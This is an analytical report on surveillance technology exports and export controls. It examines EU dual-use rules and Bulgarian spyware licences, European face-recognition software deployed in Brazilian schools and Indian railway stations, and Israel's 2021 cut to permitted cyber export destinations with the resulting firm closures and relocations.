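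The catch-all applies only to cyber-surveillance items. To meet the legal definition, a product must, among other things, take its data from "information and telecommunication systems". The guidelines exclude video surveillance systems and cameras that film people in public spaces, even high-resolution ones, because these do not collect data from such systems. Under the same guidelines, however, a whole system in which cameras work together with artificial intelligence "could potentially" qualify. The railway company is selling a system of this kind, so the catch-all may still apply.

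The passage on face recognition does not settle the question either. Under the guidelines, face recognition does not automatically meet the definition, because it also has other uses, such as confirming a person's identity. It could meet the definition where it can "monitor or analyse stored video images", which describes searching recordings. The guidelines therefore come closest to controlling searches of stored footage, which the EU ban does not cover, and are vaguer about live matching, which the ban does cover. A licensing authority could still argue that live pictures on a server are data in an information system, since the guidelines define such systems broadly enough to include any that process information electronically.

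The product must also be "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which means that this was the main purpose of its development, though it may have other uses. A company whose software also opens office doors and checks passports can say that its main purpose was identification in general. Authorities may read this condition generously, as Sweden's example shows. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes the Swedish company MSAB, whose tools bypass the passcode of a seized phone and copy its messages, photographs and passwords. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may escape control because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. If a tool that breaks into phones can fail the test, a general face-matching product is likely to fail it too.

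Under the guidelines, surveillance is covert when the people concerned cannot reasonably expect it, and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Equipment in plain view can still count if its operator uses the data for a purpose that people have not been told about. For example, surveillance at a station might be covert if a sign mentions cameras for passenger safety while the police are running a watchlist of government critics. If the sign announced face matching, the surveillance probably would not be covert, although the critics would be in just as much danger. The sign is an odd basis for a test of design, because the buyer writes it, usually long after the vendor has designed the product.

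Even if the system meets every part of the definition, the company needs a licence only if something triggers the catch-all. The authority can trigger it when the system may be intended for repression or serious abuses, but the company has to report such an intention only if it is "aware" of it. The guidelines interpret this as positive knowledge, based on the facts of the case. The mere possibility of abuse is not enough, so the company does not have to report a suspicion.

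The company may not remain deliberately ignorant, though. Under the guidelines, it should research the buyer and look for warning signs, such as the buyer's close ties to a government with a record of repression or reports of misuse of a similar product. Germany's licensing authority warns exporters that wilfully ignoring such signs may count as awareness. Human Rights Watch objects that the guidelines only recommend these checks, and that a company acts against its own interests by reporting a risk.

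The railway police might tell the company that their watchlist contains wanted criminals and missing children. Newspapers might also have reported that the country's city police use face matching to find protesters. Those reports would be a warning sign, and a careful company would ask more questions. But unless it learned that the railway police also planned to look for protesters, it could fairly conclude that it knew only of a risk, and export the system without telling anyone.

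The company therefore probably needs no licence, but the member states and the Commission decide case by case, in an expert group, which unlisted products meet the definition. The guidelines mention video surveillance in order to exclude it from the catch-all, although Human Rights Watch reads them as naming it among the products that might be covered. The Regulation also allows individual member states to go beyond the common rules and control unlisted products on grounds of public security or human rights.

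If the authority did require a licence, it would have to weigh the risk before granting one. The Regulation refers to common EU rules from 2008, under which governments refuse a licence when there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the goods for internal repression. Human Rights Watch considers the Regulation's own wording too weak, because it only requires governments to take such considerations into account.

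### Applications and refusals in 2024

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states received 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 granted and 20 refused in 2023. Refusals fell from 5.7% to 4.2% of decisions, but there were so few that a handful of cases could account for the change.

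In practice the EU licenses exports of phone surveillance but has hardly begun to license exports of face matching. Of the 320 applications, 233 were for interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. At most the other 23, or about 7%, could have concerned face recognition. The true number is probably far lower, because those 23 also include any applications for internet surveillance systems, decryption tools and forensic tools.

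European vendors lost few sales to the thirteen formal refusals in 2024, so even if they had made up for every one elsewhere, the effect on the trade would have been small. The refusal figures do not capture the whole effect of the control, however, because a vendor that expects a refusal may not apply, and a vendor that finds the procedure slow may set up in a country that has no such procedure.

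The count of applications is also incomplete. Sweden's authority told Human Rights Watch that it omits some information from its reports to the Commission for secrecy reasons. Only 14 member states supplied cyber-surveillance data for 2023. Products usually can't be matched with destinations, because the Commission asked governments, in guidelines issued in January 2024, to report the two separately. The reporting forms cover the value of refused applications but not of approved ones, so nobody outside the authorities knows how much the licensed trade is worth. The Commission explained to Human Rights Watch that few companies export such items, and that more detailed figures might reveal which companies they are.

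Human Rights Watch then asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to Brussels. Seven supplied it, and others replied that they had reported no such exports. Eleven refused and one did not reply. These twelve include France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which Human Rights Watch counts among the largest exporters. Herta is based in Spain, so Spain's practice would be the most relevant to face matching in Indian stations.

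Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although researchers had found Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, being used against Rwandan journalists and dissidents. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and had found none.

### The Bulgarian licences

Documents on individual licences are rare, but some exist for Bulgaria. On 18 June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) published findings on licences the Bulgarian government granted between 2018 and 2023 to Circles, a surveillance company based in the country. The researchers checked the documents' metadata and matched the export codes against records the economy ministry released to them.

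The licences named buyers in 15 countries, including intelligence services, police forces and private companies. Among the countries were Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Morocco, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. They covered four products:

| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Landmark | Locates mobile phone users through the network |
| VOLE | Intercepts calls remotely, most likely through weaknesses in SS7, a protocol that phone networks use to communicate with one another |
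| Saphire | Tells a mobile operator to give a device a new internet address, most likely so that someone can intercept its traffic |
| Pixcell | Captures calls, messages and data from particular phones nearby |

This equipment was of kinds on the control list, so it raised few of the doubts about design and covertness that face matching raises. The Bulgarian officials only had to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

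The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* adds buyers and prices. It lists a portable phone-tracking device worth $18,254 for Serbia's interior ministry, a few months before the December 2023 elections, and VOLE for the United Arab Emirates' signals intelligence agency, for $10,000 in 2018. The article describes these as purchases, but Human Rights Watch does not know whether Circles shipped anything under the licences, so they are evidence only that the Bulgarian government was willing to allow the exports.

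The current Regulation took effect in September 2021, so only licences granted after that can be used to judge how well it works. One of them allowed Azerbaijan's foreign intelligence service to obtain a phone-tracking system and was valid until December 2023. The licences ran for a year, so officials probably granted it around December 2022. Amnesty and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did not report the use of Pegasus against Armenian public figures until May 2023, so the officials could not have known of that finding. But researchers had already documented Azerbaijan's surveillance of journalists and activists, and governments are supposed to consider that kind of record under the 2008 rules.

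Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, and that the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses". The foreign ministry told Politico that, according to Circles' documents, the technology was for crime prevention, counter-terrorism, and search and rescue. Circles did not answer repeated requests for comment. The foreign ministry's answer relies on the seller's stated purpose, which is a weak safeguard because a security service that spies on journalists will usually describe the work as fighting crime or terrorism. The Commission replied that member states "are solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

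The Bulgarian licences go back to 2018, three years before Israel shortened its list of permitted destinations, so the timing does not support the idea that export controls elsewhere pushed Circles itself into Bulgaria. Circles belongs to the same group as NSO, but it was an independent business with European roots when NSO's owner bought it in 2014.

The Dual-Use Regulation is due for review, and The Next Web expects the Commission to present a proposal by early 2027. Human Rights Watch wants the regulation to require exporters to make serious checks and governments to publish the exporter, buyer, value and decision for every licence application. Those changes would have exposed the Bulgarian licences much sooner, but they would not add live face matching to the control list.

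## European facial recognition in Brazil and India

Investigate Europe's *Exporting Surveillance* (2026), the introduction to a series by a group of journalists, argues that European companies sell abroad what Europe restricts at home. The series has followed two products from maker to user. Software from Innovatrics, a Slovak company, took attendance in Brazilian schools, and software from Herta searches for wanted people in Indian railway stations. Both exports are well documented, but there is much less evidence that European restrictions caused them. Both companies were selling in the same regions years earlier, and in each case a local firm won the government contract and chose the software.

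### Taking attendance in Paraná

Two European decisions against face recognition in schools came before the Brazilian contract. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the school board of Skellefteå, a small northern town, for a three-week trial that used the technology to record the attendance of 22 pupils. Schmidt and Coelho (2026) explain in *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* that the authority applied the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It found the method disproportionate because a school can take attendance in less intrusive ways, and it did not accept the pupils' consent because they were in no position to refuse. In February 2020 an administrative court in Marseille stopped two projects to put face recognition at the entrances of high schools in Nice and Marseille. The court gave similar reasons, adding that badges would suffice and that the regional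 government had no legal authority to introduce the system.

Innovatrics was not involved in the Swedish case, in which a Finnish company supplied the software. The decisions did not stop any vendor from selling. They applied to one school board and one regional government, though other European schools could expect similar treatment if they tried the same thing. For vendors, this was close to a ban on schools using facial recognition, enforced case by case.

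Paraná, a southern Brazilian state of nearly 12 million people, wanted to use facial recognition to take school attendance, which the Swedish authority had rejected. Renato Feder, a technology entrepreneur, took over the state's education department in 2019 and moved much of the teaching onto digital platforms. The state cited an OECD study in which Brazilian teachers spent a third of each lesson on tasks other than teaching, and argued that automatic attendance would save some of that time. In September 2022 Celepar, an IT company owned by the state, signed a contract with the Brazilian firm Valid for a system that identifies people from photographs. Innovatrics, which has an annual turnover of a little over €23 million, supplied Valid with the face-matching software.

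*Fast and Economical*, Innovatrics' own case study, describes how the system works. The teacher takes one to four pictures of the class with a phone. An app sends them to Google's cloud servers, where the software finds each face and compares it with the faces on a list. The app then shows who is present and who is absent, and the teacher can photograph anyone it has missed. The main difficulty was processing more than 24,000 classes at peak times. The company estimates that a conventional design would have needed over 17,000 servers.

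Accounts of the system's scale differ. Diário do Noroeste, a regional newspaper, reported that it had reached 1,667 schools by May of its first year. Schmidt and Coelho give more than 1,700, and Innovatrics planned for over 2,100. Most reports repeat the figure of a million pupils, which is the number the system was built for. The only figure Innovatrics gives for actual daily use is more than 200,000 pupils during the pilot.

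The state's contract required 95% accuracy. Schmidt and Coelho report that researchers at São Paulo State University tested the system in one Paraná school and measured 91.1% on average. If accuracy here means the share of pupils in the room whom the software recognised, it would miss two or three pupils in a class of 30, compared with one or two at the required standard. The attendance check took two minutes on average instead of the promised 30 seconds. The test covered only one school, but eight in ten teachers surveyed by one of their unions considered the system less effective than taking attendance in person.

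Wrongly marking a pupil absent can be serious in Brazil because poor families receive Bolsa Família, a cash benefit, only if their children go to school. Pupils over six must attend at least three quarters of their classes. Schmidt and Coelho found no family that had lost the benefit because of an error. The education department told them that teachers could correct mistakes and that technical failures did not directly affect eligibility. In its case study, however, Innovatrics advertised as an advantage of the system that, with attendance data updated in real time, a family can receive benefits if the child attends enough classes.

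### The Brazilian order and the trial in Lisbon

On 4 August 2026 Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, ordered Paraná to stop using face recognition for school attendance. ANPD's *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026) covered every contractor and subcontractor that handles the data, and gave the education department ten working days to prove that all of them had stopped.

ANPD (2026) gave its reasons in a technical note. A resolution signed by the state's education secretary was too weak a legal basis for collecting children's biometric data on this scale. The technology was also unnecessary, since the same resolution let teachers take attendance by hand when the internet failed. The department had produced no study showing that the technology saved lesson time, and no evidence that the software had been independently tested on children, whose faces change so quickly that stored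 images soon go out of date. The department also could not show how it checked that the supplier deleted pupils' photographs and did not train its algorithms on them.

The Swedish authority and the Marseille court had given largely the same reasons. Caitlin Bishop of the campaign group Privacy International had told Schmidt and Coelho that Brazilian law was not very different from European law and that the problem was enforcement. The order supports Bishop's view. Sweden's authority acted against a three-week trial with 22 pupils. The ANPD opened its investigation in December 2024, about a year and a half after Paraná had made the system permanent, and took another twenty months to stop it. In the meantime, a vendor could supply a whole state and use the project to win other customers.

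*Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) reported on 3 December that, after the order, the ANPD had opened proceedings that could lead to sanctions, with the state's defence due on 15 December. Other Brazilian states may also have to reconsider their use of face recognition in schools. The research organisation InternetLab counts seven that use it. *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition* (Ramiro, 2026) adds that the federal education ministry now advises schools against it, although its guidelines are not binding.

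The system had returned to Europe before the suspension. United Lisbon International School, a private school in Portugal, tested it for three months under a 2024 agreement with Celepar. Diário do Noroeste described the technology as Celepar's own and reported that the state hoped to extend it to Portuguese public schools. Celepar has since confirmed that no permanent contract followed. The Portuguese data protection authority announced an inquiry only after Investigate Europe had asked about the trial. So although the GDPR rulings made attendance systems like this risky for European schools, a school could still try one until a regulator noticed.

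### Herta in India's stations, prisons and cities

The Indian railway project also began with a tender. In 2022 a Delhi company won an €11.5 million contract for video surveillance at hundreds of stations in eastern India, and the system's face recognition runs on Herta's software. By 2025, according to Schmidt and colleagues, Eastern Railway had 540 face recognition systems working at 143 of the 392 stations planned.

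One of Herta's local partners put the watchlist at about a million people. If Herta's software made errors at the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for another product in London, a list that long would raise a false alert for about one in 100 passes at the same threshold. Around a million people a day pass through Howrah station in Kolkata, so if each passed one camera, police there would receive roughly 10,000 false alerts a day, too many to follow up. Presumably, either the operators have set a much stricter threshold, which lets more wanted people walk past, or the police ignore most of the alerts. The partner said that alerts go to an armed force with the power to stop people, so any alert it acts on can be serious for the person concerned. Schmidt and colleagues found no way for a traveller to contest a false match.

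Herta's software also runs in three Delhi prison complexes, Tihar, Mandoli and Rohini, under a contract reportedly worth 352 million rupees (€3.2 million). In a marketing presentation, the company claimed 140 face recognition cameras in Ahmedabad's "safe city" programme. A partner described a system at the Ram temple in Ayodhya that alerts local police, and said two more temples would follow. A source at one partner estimated that Herta's software handles more than 4,000 cameras across India. Most of these details come from people who sell the systems and have reason to exaggerate the size of the business. Herta confirmed that India uses its technology but would not discuss individual customers, and the Indian authorities did not answer questions.

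Schmidt and colleagues asked four scholars of EU law about these projects, and all four thought the Eastern Railway and Ahmedabad systems would be unlawful in the EU. Catherine Jasserand of KU Leuven said both are too broad for the exceptions to the ban on live matching by police. Spain could not use the exceptions anyway, because it has not passed the national law they require. The ban covers only places open to the public, so a European prison could in principle use software similar to that in the prisons, subject to other rules. The description "banned in Europe" therefore fits the largest Indian project but not the whole Indian business.

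Herta has also received more than €3.3 million in EU research funding since 2020. The largest grant, €2.36 million between 2022 and 2024, supported a project called FUTURE, which analysed the behaviour of crowds. An archived page from the project's website describes its face recognition as a tool for police to identify suspects and terrorists quickly. Herta said that EU money does not finance particular deployments, but accepted that the research may contribute to its products in general. Herta's share of the railway contract is not public, but the contract covers the whole surveillance system, so the company may have received more from the grants.

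### The firm between the maker and the government

Neither maker held the main government contract. Paraná's education department worked through Celepar, which hired Valid, which brought in Innovatrics. In eastern India, the Delhi company holds the railway contract. Herta had sold through a local contractor before. Biometric Update's *Herta facial recognition secures Uruguay football stadiums* reports that a local firm, DDBA, won a public tender and then selected Herta's software, which Montevideo's Centenario stadium began using in April 2017. Innovatrics also says part of its business in Latin America is selling to local integrators.

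Software makers have ordinary reasons to sell through integrators. An integrator knows the language and the procurement rules, and it can supply the cameras and servers that a small software company does not make. But the arrangement also gives the maker an answer to its critics. Herta told Schmidt and colleagues that it has no say over what governments and integrators do with its software in a particular place.

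This is probably true of daily use, since Herta does not choose whom the Indian police put on their watchlist. But the company decides whether to supply the software, and it knew enough about the Ahmedabad project to advertise it. Innovatrics worked more closely with its customer. It says its Slovak staff were in contact with the Brazilian team every day during the most critical stages of the launch. With that much involvement, Innovatrics could have asked for tests on children's faces before going ahead, or refused to continue without them.

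The law mostly deals with the firms that deploy the software rather than the firm that supplies it. In 2025 a prosecutor sued the state, Celepar and Valid over the Paraná system. The ANPD lists the education department and the same two companies as having handled the pupils' data. SC Media's *Brazil's data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026) names Innovatrics as the source of the software, but the ANPD's order can affect Innovatrics only indirectly, because the department must make all its contractors stop.

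Integrators also make it easier to replace a supplier. If Slovakia had forbidden the export, Valid would still have had its contract with Celepar and could have licensed face matching from another company. Switching after the launch would have been harder, because one vendor's face templates generally don't work in another's software, and Valid would have had to create new ones from the pupils' photographs. That would probably have delayed the project by a few months at most.

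Integrators also make displacement harder to measure. The €11.5 million railway contract pays for a complete video surveillance system, of which Herta's part is an unknown fraction. If the contract covers all 392 stations, the whole system comes to about €29,000 per station. A study that recorded the full contract as a Spanish export would greatly overstate what Herta sold.

### What the dates rule out

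Set side by side, the European restrictions and the companies' foreign business look like this:

| Date | Restriction in Europe | Innovatrics | Herta |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | | | Supplies a few cameras in Mumbai |
| 2016–2017 | | Already has customers in Latin America | Software enters use in a Uruguayan stadium |
| August 2019 | Sweden fines a school board | | |
| November 2019 | | Reports 30 million people enrolled in Latin America | |
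| February 2020 | Marseille court stops two school projects | | |
| 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Opens an office in São Paulo | |
| 2022 | | Valid signs the Paraná contract | Delhi company wins the railway tender |
| February 2025 | Ban on live matching by police applies | | |

The ban fairly clearly did not prompt Herta's expansion into India, since it came well after both the company's arrival there and the railway tender. Some of the cameras are newer than the ban, including about a hundred installed at Howrah in the year before July 2026, though railway officials would not confirm whether these use Herta's software. A count of cameras would therefore show growth after February 2025, but the ban did not cause that growth if the new cameras belong to the 2022 plan.

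After the gang rape and murder of a student in Delhi in 2012, the Indian government set up the Nirbhaya Fund for women's safety. The fund had paid out about 58 billion rupees (€532 million) by March 2025, roughly half of it for surveillance and policing. Schmidt and colleagues link at least part of Herta's Indian business to the fund. A former senior researcher at Herta said that data from the early Indian projects was central to fixing the software's poor results on non-white faces. Herta says it doesn't use customers' data for training by default. If the researcher is right, Herta had a technical reason to work in India that would have applied even if every police force in Europe had been free to buy its software.

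Herta may have had more European business to lose than the German federal police's trial in Berlin suggests. Schmidt and colleagues published a map in *Computer Weekly*, based on Herta's marketing material, that lists the Dutch police, the Spanish national police and Sofia's city hall among Herta's users. The map does not show what they used the software for, and the ban on live matching does not cover searches of recorded footage. Even if some of these customers stopped buying, they did so too late to explain a contract from 2022.

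The dates are less decisive for Innovatrics, since both school decisions came before the Paraná contract, but its Latin American business is older than either decision. Biometric Update's *Biometrics software firm Innovatrics opens Atlanta and Singapore offices* shows that the company was already serving customers there in 2016. Three months after the Swedish fine in August, Biometric Update's *Innovatrics says Latin American biometrics market growing, expects larger share* reported that 30 million people were enrolled in the region, far too many to have signed up in that time. Five Brazilian states were using the company's system for driving licences.

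When Innovatrics opened its São Paulo office in September 2021, it said it was "experiencing a surge in demand from South America". This account is not neutral, but nobody was asking the company about European school rules at the time, so it had little reason to hide a connection. School rulings in Sweden and France are also unlikely to explain the company's wider expansion, which by September 2022 included offices in Washington, Singapore, India and Taiwan, according to Innovatrics' *Accurate, Fast, Efficient*.

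The ANPD's file suggests that the Paraná project began before the 2022 contract. The education department dated its hiring of Valid to 2020 and its privacy risk assessment to January 2021. A complaint to the ANPD said schools first used the system in 2021, while the department said they started in 2023. Whichever dates are right, the state wanted the system for its own reasons and Valid won the work in a tender. Even if European schools had been free to buy attendance software, Valid would still have needed a supplier, and Innovatrics could have served it alongside its European customers.

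The European decisions could have contributed in one way, by freeing engineers in Slovakia, who did a good deal of work to launch the system. Innovatrics might have turned Valid down if European schools had kept those engineers busy. But Schmidt and Coelho mention no European school that had bought the company's attendance software before the decisions. Without such customers, there were no engineers to free and no lost sales to divide by in a displacement rate.

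Innovatrics' next sales effort, in Chile, is a better candidate for displacement. In the summer of 2023 one of its representatives met officials from Chile's education ministry and argued for face recognition in schools and kindergartens across the country, citing more than a thousand Brazilian schools as a model. The representative was building on success in a nearby market, as vendors do with or without a ban, though a company that could sell freely to schools at home might have put less effort into Chile. The planned pilot never took place.

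Even if the European decisions had caused the whole Paraná sale, the sale would have replaced little business. Queiroz puts the contract between Celepar and Valid, including its amendments, at 12.13 million reais, or about €2 million. That is about €500,000 a year over the four years from September 2022, or around 2% of Innovatrics' turnover. Valid must also have kept part of the money.

European restrictions almost certainly did not cause the railway contract, and they probably did not cause the Paraná contract either, but they did not stop either export. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, objects that companies profit abroad from tools Europe considers too dangerous for its own citizens. His objection holds whether or not the ban shifted any sales abroad. The record does not support the argument that Europe pushed the surveillance onto Brazilians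 and Indians by protecting its own pupils and travellers, or that weaker European rules would have spared them.

### Clearview AI and the customers left to it

Clearview AI, an American company, built its database of faces from photographs collected on the internet, and police use it to identify strangers in pictures. Ramiro notes that several European data protection authorities fined the vendor itself for collecting the data illegally. In Skellefteå, the authority fined the school board that used facial recognition software, but not its maker. Clearview could not leave the legal risk to a customer or an integrator in the same way, because it had gathered the photographs itself.

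Clearview also faces a restriction at home. After a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union, it is permanently barred throughout the United States from giving most businesses and other private entities access to its database. It can still sell to US police forces, whereas the EU's ban on live matching took away vendors' police customers and left them the private ones.

Clearview therefore had a large home market and less need than a European vendor to look for buyers in countries with weaker rules. Any displacement would appear as extra sales to American police, or to governments whose regulators had not acted against it. The fines don't show how much European business Clearview stood to lose.

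## Israeli firms that moved after export licences were cut

In November 2021 Israel cut the list of countries to which its firms could easily sell hacking and surveillance tools from 102 to 37. Some Israeli spyware firms depended on governments that were no longer on the list, so they had more reason to move than Innovatrics or Herta, which had lost few existing customers to European restrictions. Several of the Israeli firms closed within two years, and dozens of Israeli hackers took jobs abroad, some of them in Barcelona. Intellexa, the best-known Israeli-run vendor based outside Israel, had never been under the country's licensing system.

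The cut restricted exports and did not limit what Israeli agencies could use at home. It mainly hit spyware, which is only partly AI.

### Marketing licences, export licences and the list

Israel's Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA), part of the defence ministry, licenses exports of both weapons and spyware. A firm needs a marketing licence before it can offer a product abroad, except in countries on an exemption list, and an export licence before it can deliver. The ministry examines each deal with the foreign ministry, the army and other bodies, usually in about 45 days, according to *Export controls strangling Israel's cyberattack industry*, an April 2022 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

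*Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) gives the new list of 37 countries. Thirty are European, and the others are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all reported customers of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, are not on the list. Poland and Hungary are the only EU members left out.

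Firms could still apply for a special licence to sell elsewhere, according to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*. Although the 65 other countries had formally lost only an exemption, the ministry almost stopped approving sales to them. By April 2022, executives were telling Globes that it granted hardly any licences outside the list and had cancelled some existing permits before they expired. Haaretz's *Headhunters and American Money Are Luring Israeli Hackers to New Cyber Firm* (2023) reported that most firms had failed to get a licence for even one new deal in 18 months.

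The ministry confirmed that it had tightened supervision and rewritten the declaration that a buyer's government must sign. It does not disclose its licensing policy, so most of the detail comes from leaks and from anonymous executives, who wanted the government to relent and had reason to call the policy ruinous. The accounts also differ. Globes gives 38 countries instead of 37, and a year later it reported that DECA was refusing sales to India, which is on the list that Orbach published. Either one report is wrong or being on the list did not guarantee approval.

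Estimates of the trade at stake vary widely. Globes put Israel's exports of intelligence and cyber systems at about $450 million in 2021, or 4% of all defence exports. Orbach's figures imply about $1 billion a year for offensive cyber, a tenth of the Israeli cybersecurity sector's revenue. The first figure covers defence exports and the second covers company revenue, which may explain part of the gap. Neither separates sales to the 65 countries from sales to the 37, so they can't be used to calculate the lost sales.

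### Nemesis, QuaDream and the firms that closed

Nemesis, a small competitor of NSO with no website, closed in April 2022. Senior people in the industry told Globes that DECA had refused the company licences for South America and Africa and had kept extending its review of other applications. Nemesis could no longer pay its programmers, who expected very high salaries. The company did not comment.

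QuaDream was a more serious competitor. Former NSO employees helped to found it in 2016, and its spyware broke into iPhones. By 2021 it had dozens of employees and at least ten customers, reportedly including Ghana and Saudi Arabia. That July an international group of newspapers exposed abuses of NSO's spyware, Pegasus, and QuaDream saw a chance to win governments that no longer wanted to deal with NSO. It sent a sales team to Morocco within days of a report that Moroccan intelligence services had used Pegasus against people in France, an allegation Morocco denied. QuaDream might therefore have grown without the licence cut.

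QuaDream shrank for a year and closed in April 2023, when it had about 40 employees left. In a March 2023 court filing quoted by Globes, it blamed the cut in permitted export destinations from 102 countries to 37 for "a severe financial crisis in the entire industry". QuaDream was responding to a former employee's claim, so it had an interest in blaming the government. It also traced the crisis to public exposure of the industry from 2018 onwards, and mentioned a setback in November 2022 that it did not explain. A week before the closure, the Citizen Lab linked QuaDream's spyware to surveillance by five governments. That report may have hastened the closure, but the layoffs had begun months earlier.

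Other firms gave up phone hacking or disappeared. Cognyte, a larger surveillance company, closed its phone-hacking subsidiary, Ace Labs. By October 2023, Haaretz had listed five firms as closed: Nemesis, QuaDream, Wintego, Kela and Magen. It added that some of them might have only claimed to close while moving abroad or changing their names. Some firms stayed in business by switching to "passive" surveillance, which is less intrusive and which Israel regulates less strictly.

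The licence cut coincided with another blow. In the same month, the United States put NSO and a second Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List. Comparing firms by their markets helps to separate the two:

| Firm | Markets before the cut | On the US Entity List | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemesis | Sought buyers in South America and Africa | No | Closed in April 2022 |
| QuaDream | Middle East, Africa, East Asia | No | Closed in April 2023 |
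| NSO | Many countries, several of them no longer listed | Yes | Dismissed 150 employees in August 2022 but survived |
| Paragon | Western Europe and North America | No | Kept about 200 employees and attracted an American buyer |

Nemesis and QuaDream closed even though they were not on the Entity List, while Paragon, which had always planned to sell only to democracies, did comparatively well. This fits the view that lost licences did much of the damage. But the comparison covers only four firms, and Paragon also had the advantages of tens of millions of dollars from investors and a less intrusive product, which extracted messages from chat apps without using the phone's camera or microphone. American pressure could also have hurt QuaDream indirectly, by making investors wary of the whole Israeli industry.

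### The teams in Barcelona

In the summer of 2023 an Israeli headhunter advertised a job in Spain for a senior vulnerability researcher, someone who finds software flaws that attackers can use to break in. Haaretz identified the employer as Defense Prime, a company registered in the United States and founded by Israelis living there. It offered twice the pay of Israeli firms and covered a family's move to Barcelona. At least four senior hackers joined. Two came from Israeli cyber firms, one from an Israeli-owned company in Singapore and one from an Israeli defence body. Of these, only the two from Israeli firms could have left as a direct result of the licence cut.

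La Marea's *‘Hackers’ israelíes especializados en ‘software’ espía se trasladan a Barcelona, según ‘Haaretz’* (2024) summarises a later Haaretz article, in which an industry executive estimated that half of the about six elite Israeli groups of this kind had moved to Spain. One was Defense Prime's team, led by NSO's first researcher. Another had just arrived from Singapore rather than Israel, after working there for BlueOcean, a company owned by a former Israeli air force officer.

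The new companies in Barcelona deal in exploits, which are methods of using a weakness to break into a device. An exploit is an essential part of spyware, but a buyer also needs software to extract the data and a system from which to run the operation. The arrival of three teams therefore did not by itself give Spain three spyware companies equivalent to NSO.

Some of these people would have left anyway. Spyware researchers often change employers. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) found that founders in the industry had been involved in 2.2 companies on average. Former NSO employees set up Interionet in 2015 and QuaDream a year later, long before export licences were cut. DarkMatter, a company backed by the United Arab Emirates, had tried to recruit Israelis with salaries rumoured to reach $1 million. In 2023 the Israeli government's plan to weaken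 the courts gave people another reason to leave. But firms that could not win new contracts were poorly placed to keep staff who had offers from Barcelona.

None of the reporting shows Defense Prime selling to Ghana, Saudi Arabia or any other government that QuaDream had served. Defense Prime works under American law, and Haaretz describes it as part of a wave of firms serving, or backed by, Western defence establishments. If its buyers are mainly Western agencies, Israel's licence cut moved skilled researchers into a different market, away from the governments it was meant to exclude.

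### Intellexa in Cyprus and Greece

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) traced Intellexa's history through leaked corporate files. The company's founder, Tal Dilian, once commanded an elite Israeli intelligence unit. He set up business in Cyprus in 2008, thirteen years before the licence cut. From there he could sell without asking the Israeli defence ministry for permission and still travel home to recruit hackers as they left the army. The first company, Circles, also held the Bulgarian licences. It reportedly reached annual sales of more than $100 million before Dilian and his partners sold it in 2014.

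Cyprus, as an EU member, was supposed to license exports of surveillance technology, but it enforced the rules weakly. In 2023 a Cypriot official told parliament that the responsible ministry had never licensed a spyware export, then had to retract the statement under questioning. NSO has said that it exported from Cyprus, but the Cypriot government has denied ever giving it a licence. In 2019, two years before Israel cut export licences, the head of the island's intelligence service counted 29 Israeli-owned surveillance technology companies there, according to the Cypriot journalist Makarios Drousiotis.

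Intellexa was not in Israel when the country cut export licences in 2021, and a scandal had forced its move from Cyprus to Greece. In 2019 a company owned by Dilian upgraded the wireless network at Larnaca airport in Cyprus and installed three access points that took personal data from more than nine million mobile devices. After Dilian moved the operation to Greece, Intellexa's Predator spyware turned up on the phones of a journalist and an opposition politician there, which caused another scandal.

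Intellexa did gain from the cut, however. In April 2022 Globes listed Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Oman among its customers, all countries for which DECA no longer gave permits. Sources told Haaretz that Intellexa had won lucrative contracts that firms in Israel had been forced to turn down. These sources include Intellexa's competitors, who were arguing that the policy only helped people like Dilian. Some of the five countries may also have bought Predator before the cut. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) notes that Egypt, for instance, had used Pegasus and Predator at the same time on one opposition politician's phone. Losing one supplier would therefore not have left Egypt without spyware.

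A contract that passes to Intellexa from an Israeli firm refused an export licence counts as substitution, because the refused firm gets nothing from it. This applies even though Intellexa's owners and many of its senior staff are Israeli.

### What has to move

"Relocation" can mean several things for a spyware firm, and the cases suggest that some parts of the business are much easier to move than others.

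| Part of the business | How easily it moved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Easily, at a price | Dozens left, and Defense Prime doubled their pay |
| Code and known weaknesses | With difficulty | Taking them abroad requires a permit |
| Legal entity | Very easily | Intellexa's network spread over several countries |
| Licensing authority | Easily, for products developed outside Israel | Dilian used Cyprus to avoid Israeli approval |
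| Customers | Sometimes | Intellexa won contracts, but no record shows the Barcelona teams doing so |

Israel has never seriously applied its export law to people. An executive who had lost staff told Haaretz, "We're not North Korea", meaning that the state could not tell citizens where to live and work. Israel does apply the law to goods and companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli tech firm indicted over defense export violations* reports that in June 2026 prosecutors charged Ability Computer and Software Industries and two of its officials, under a plea agreement, over alleged export violations worth about 35 million shekels. A court order keeps most details secret, including what the company sold.

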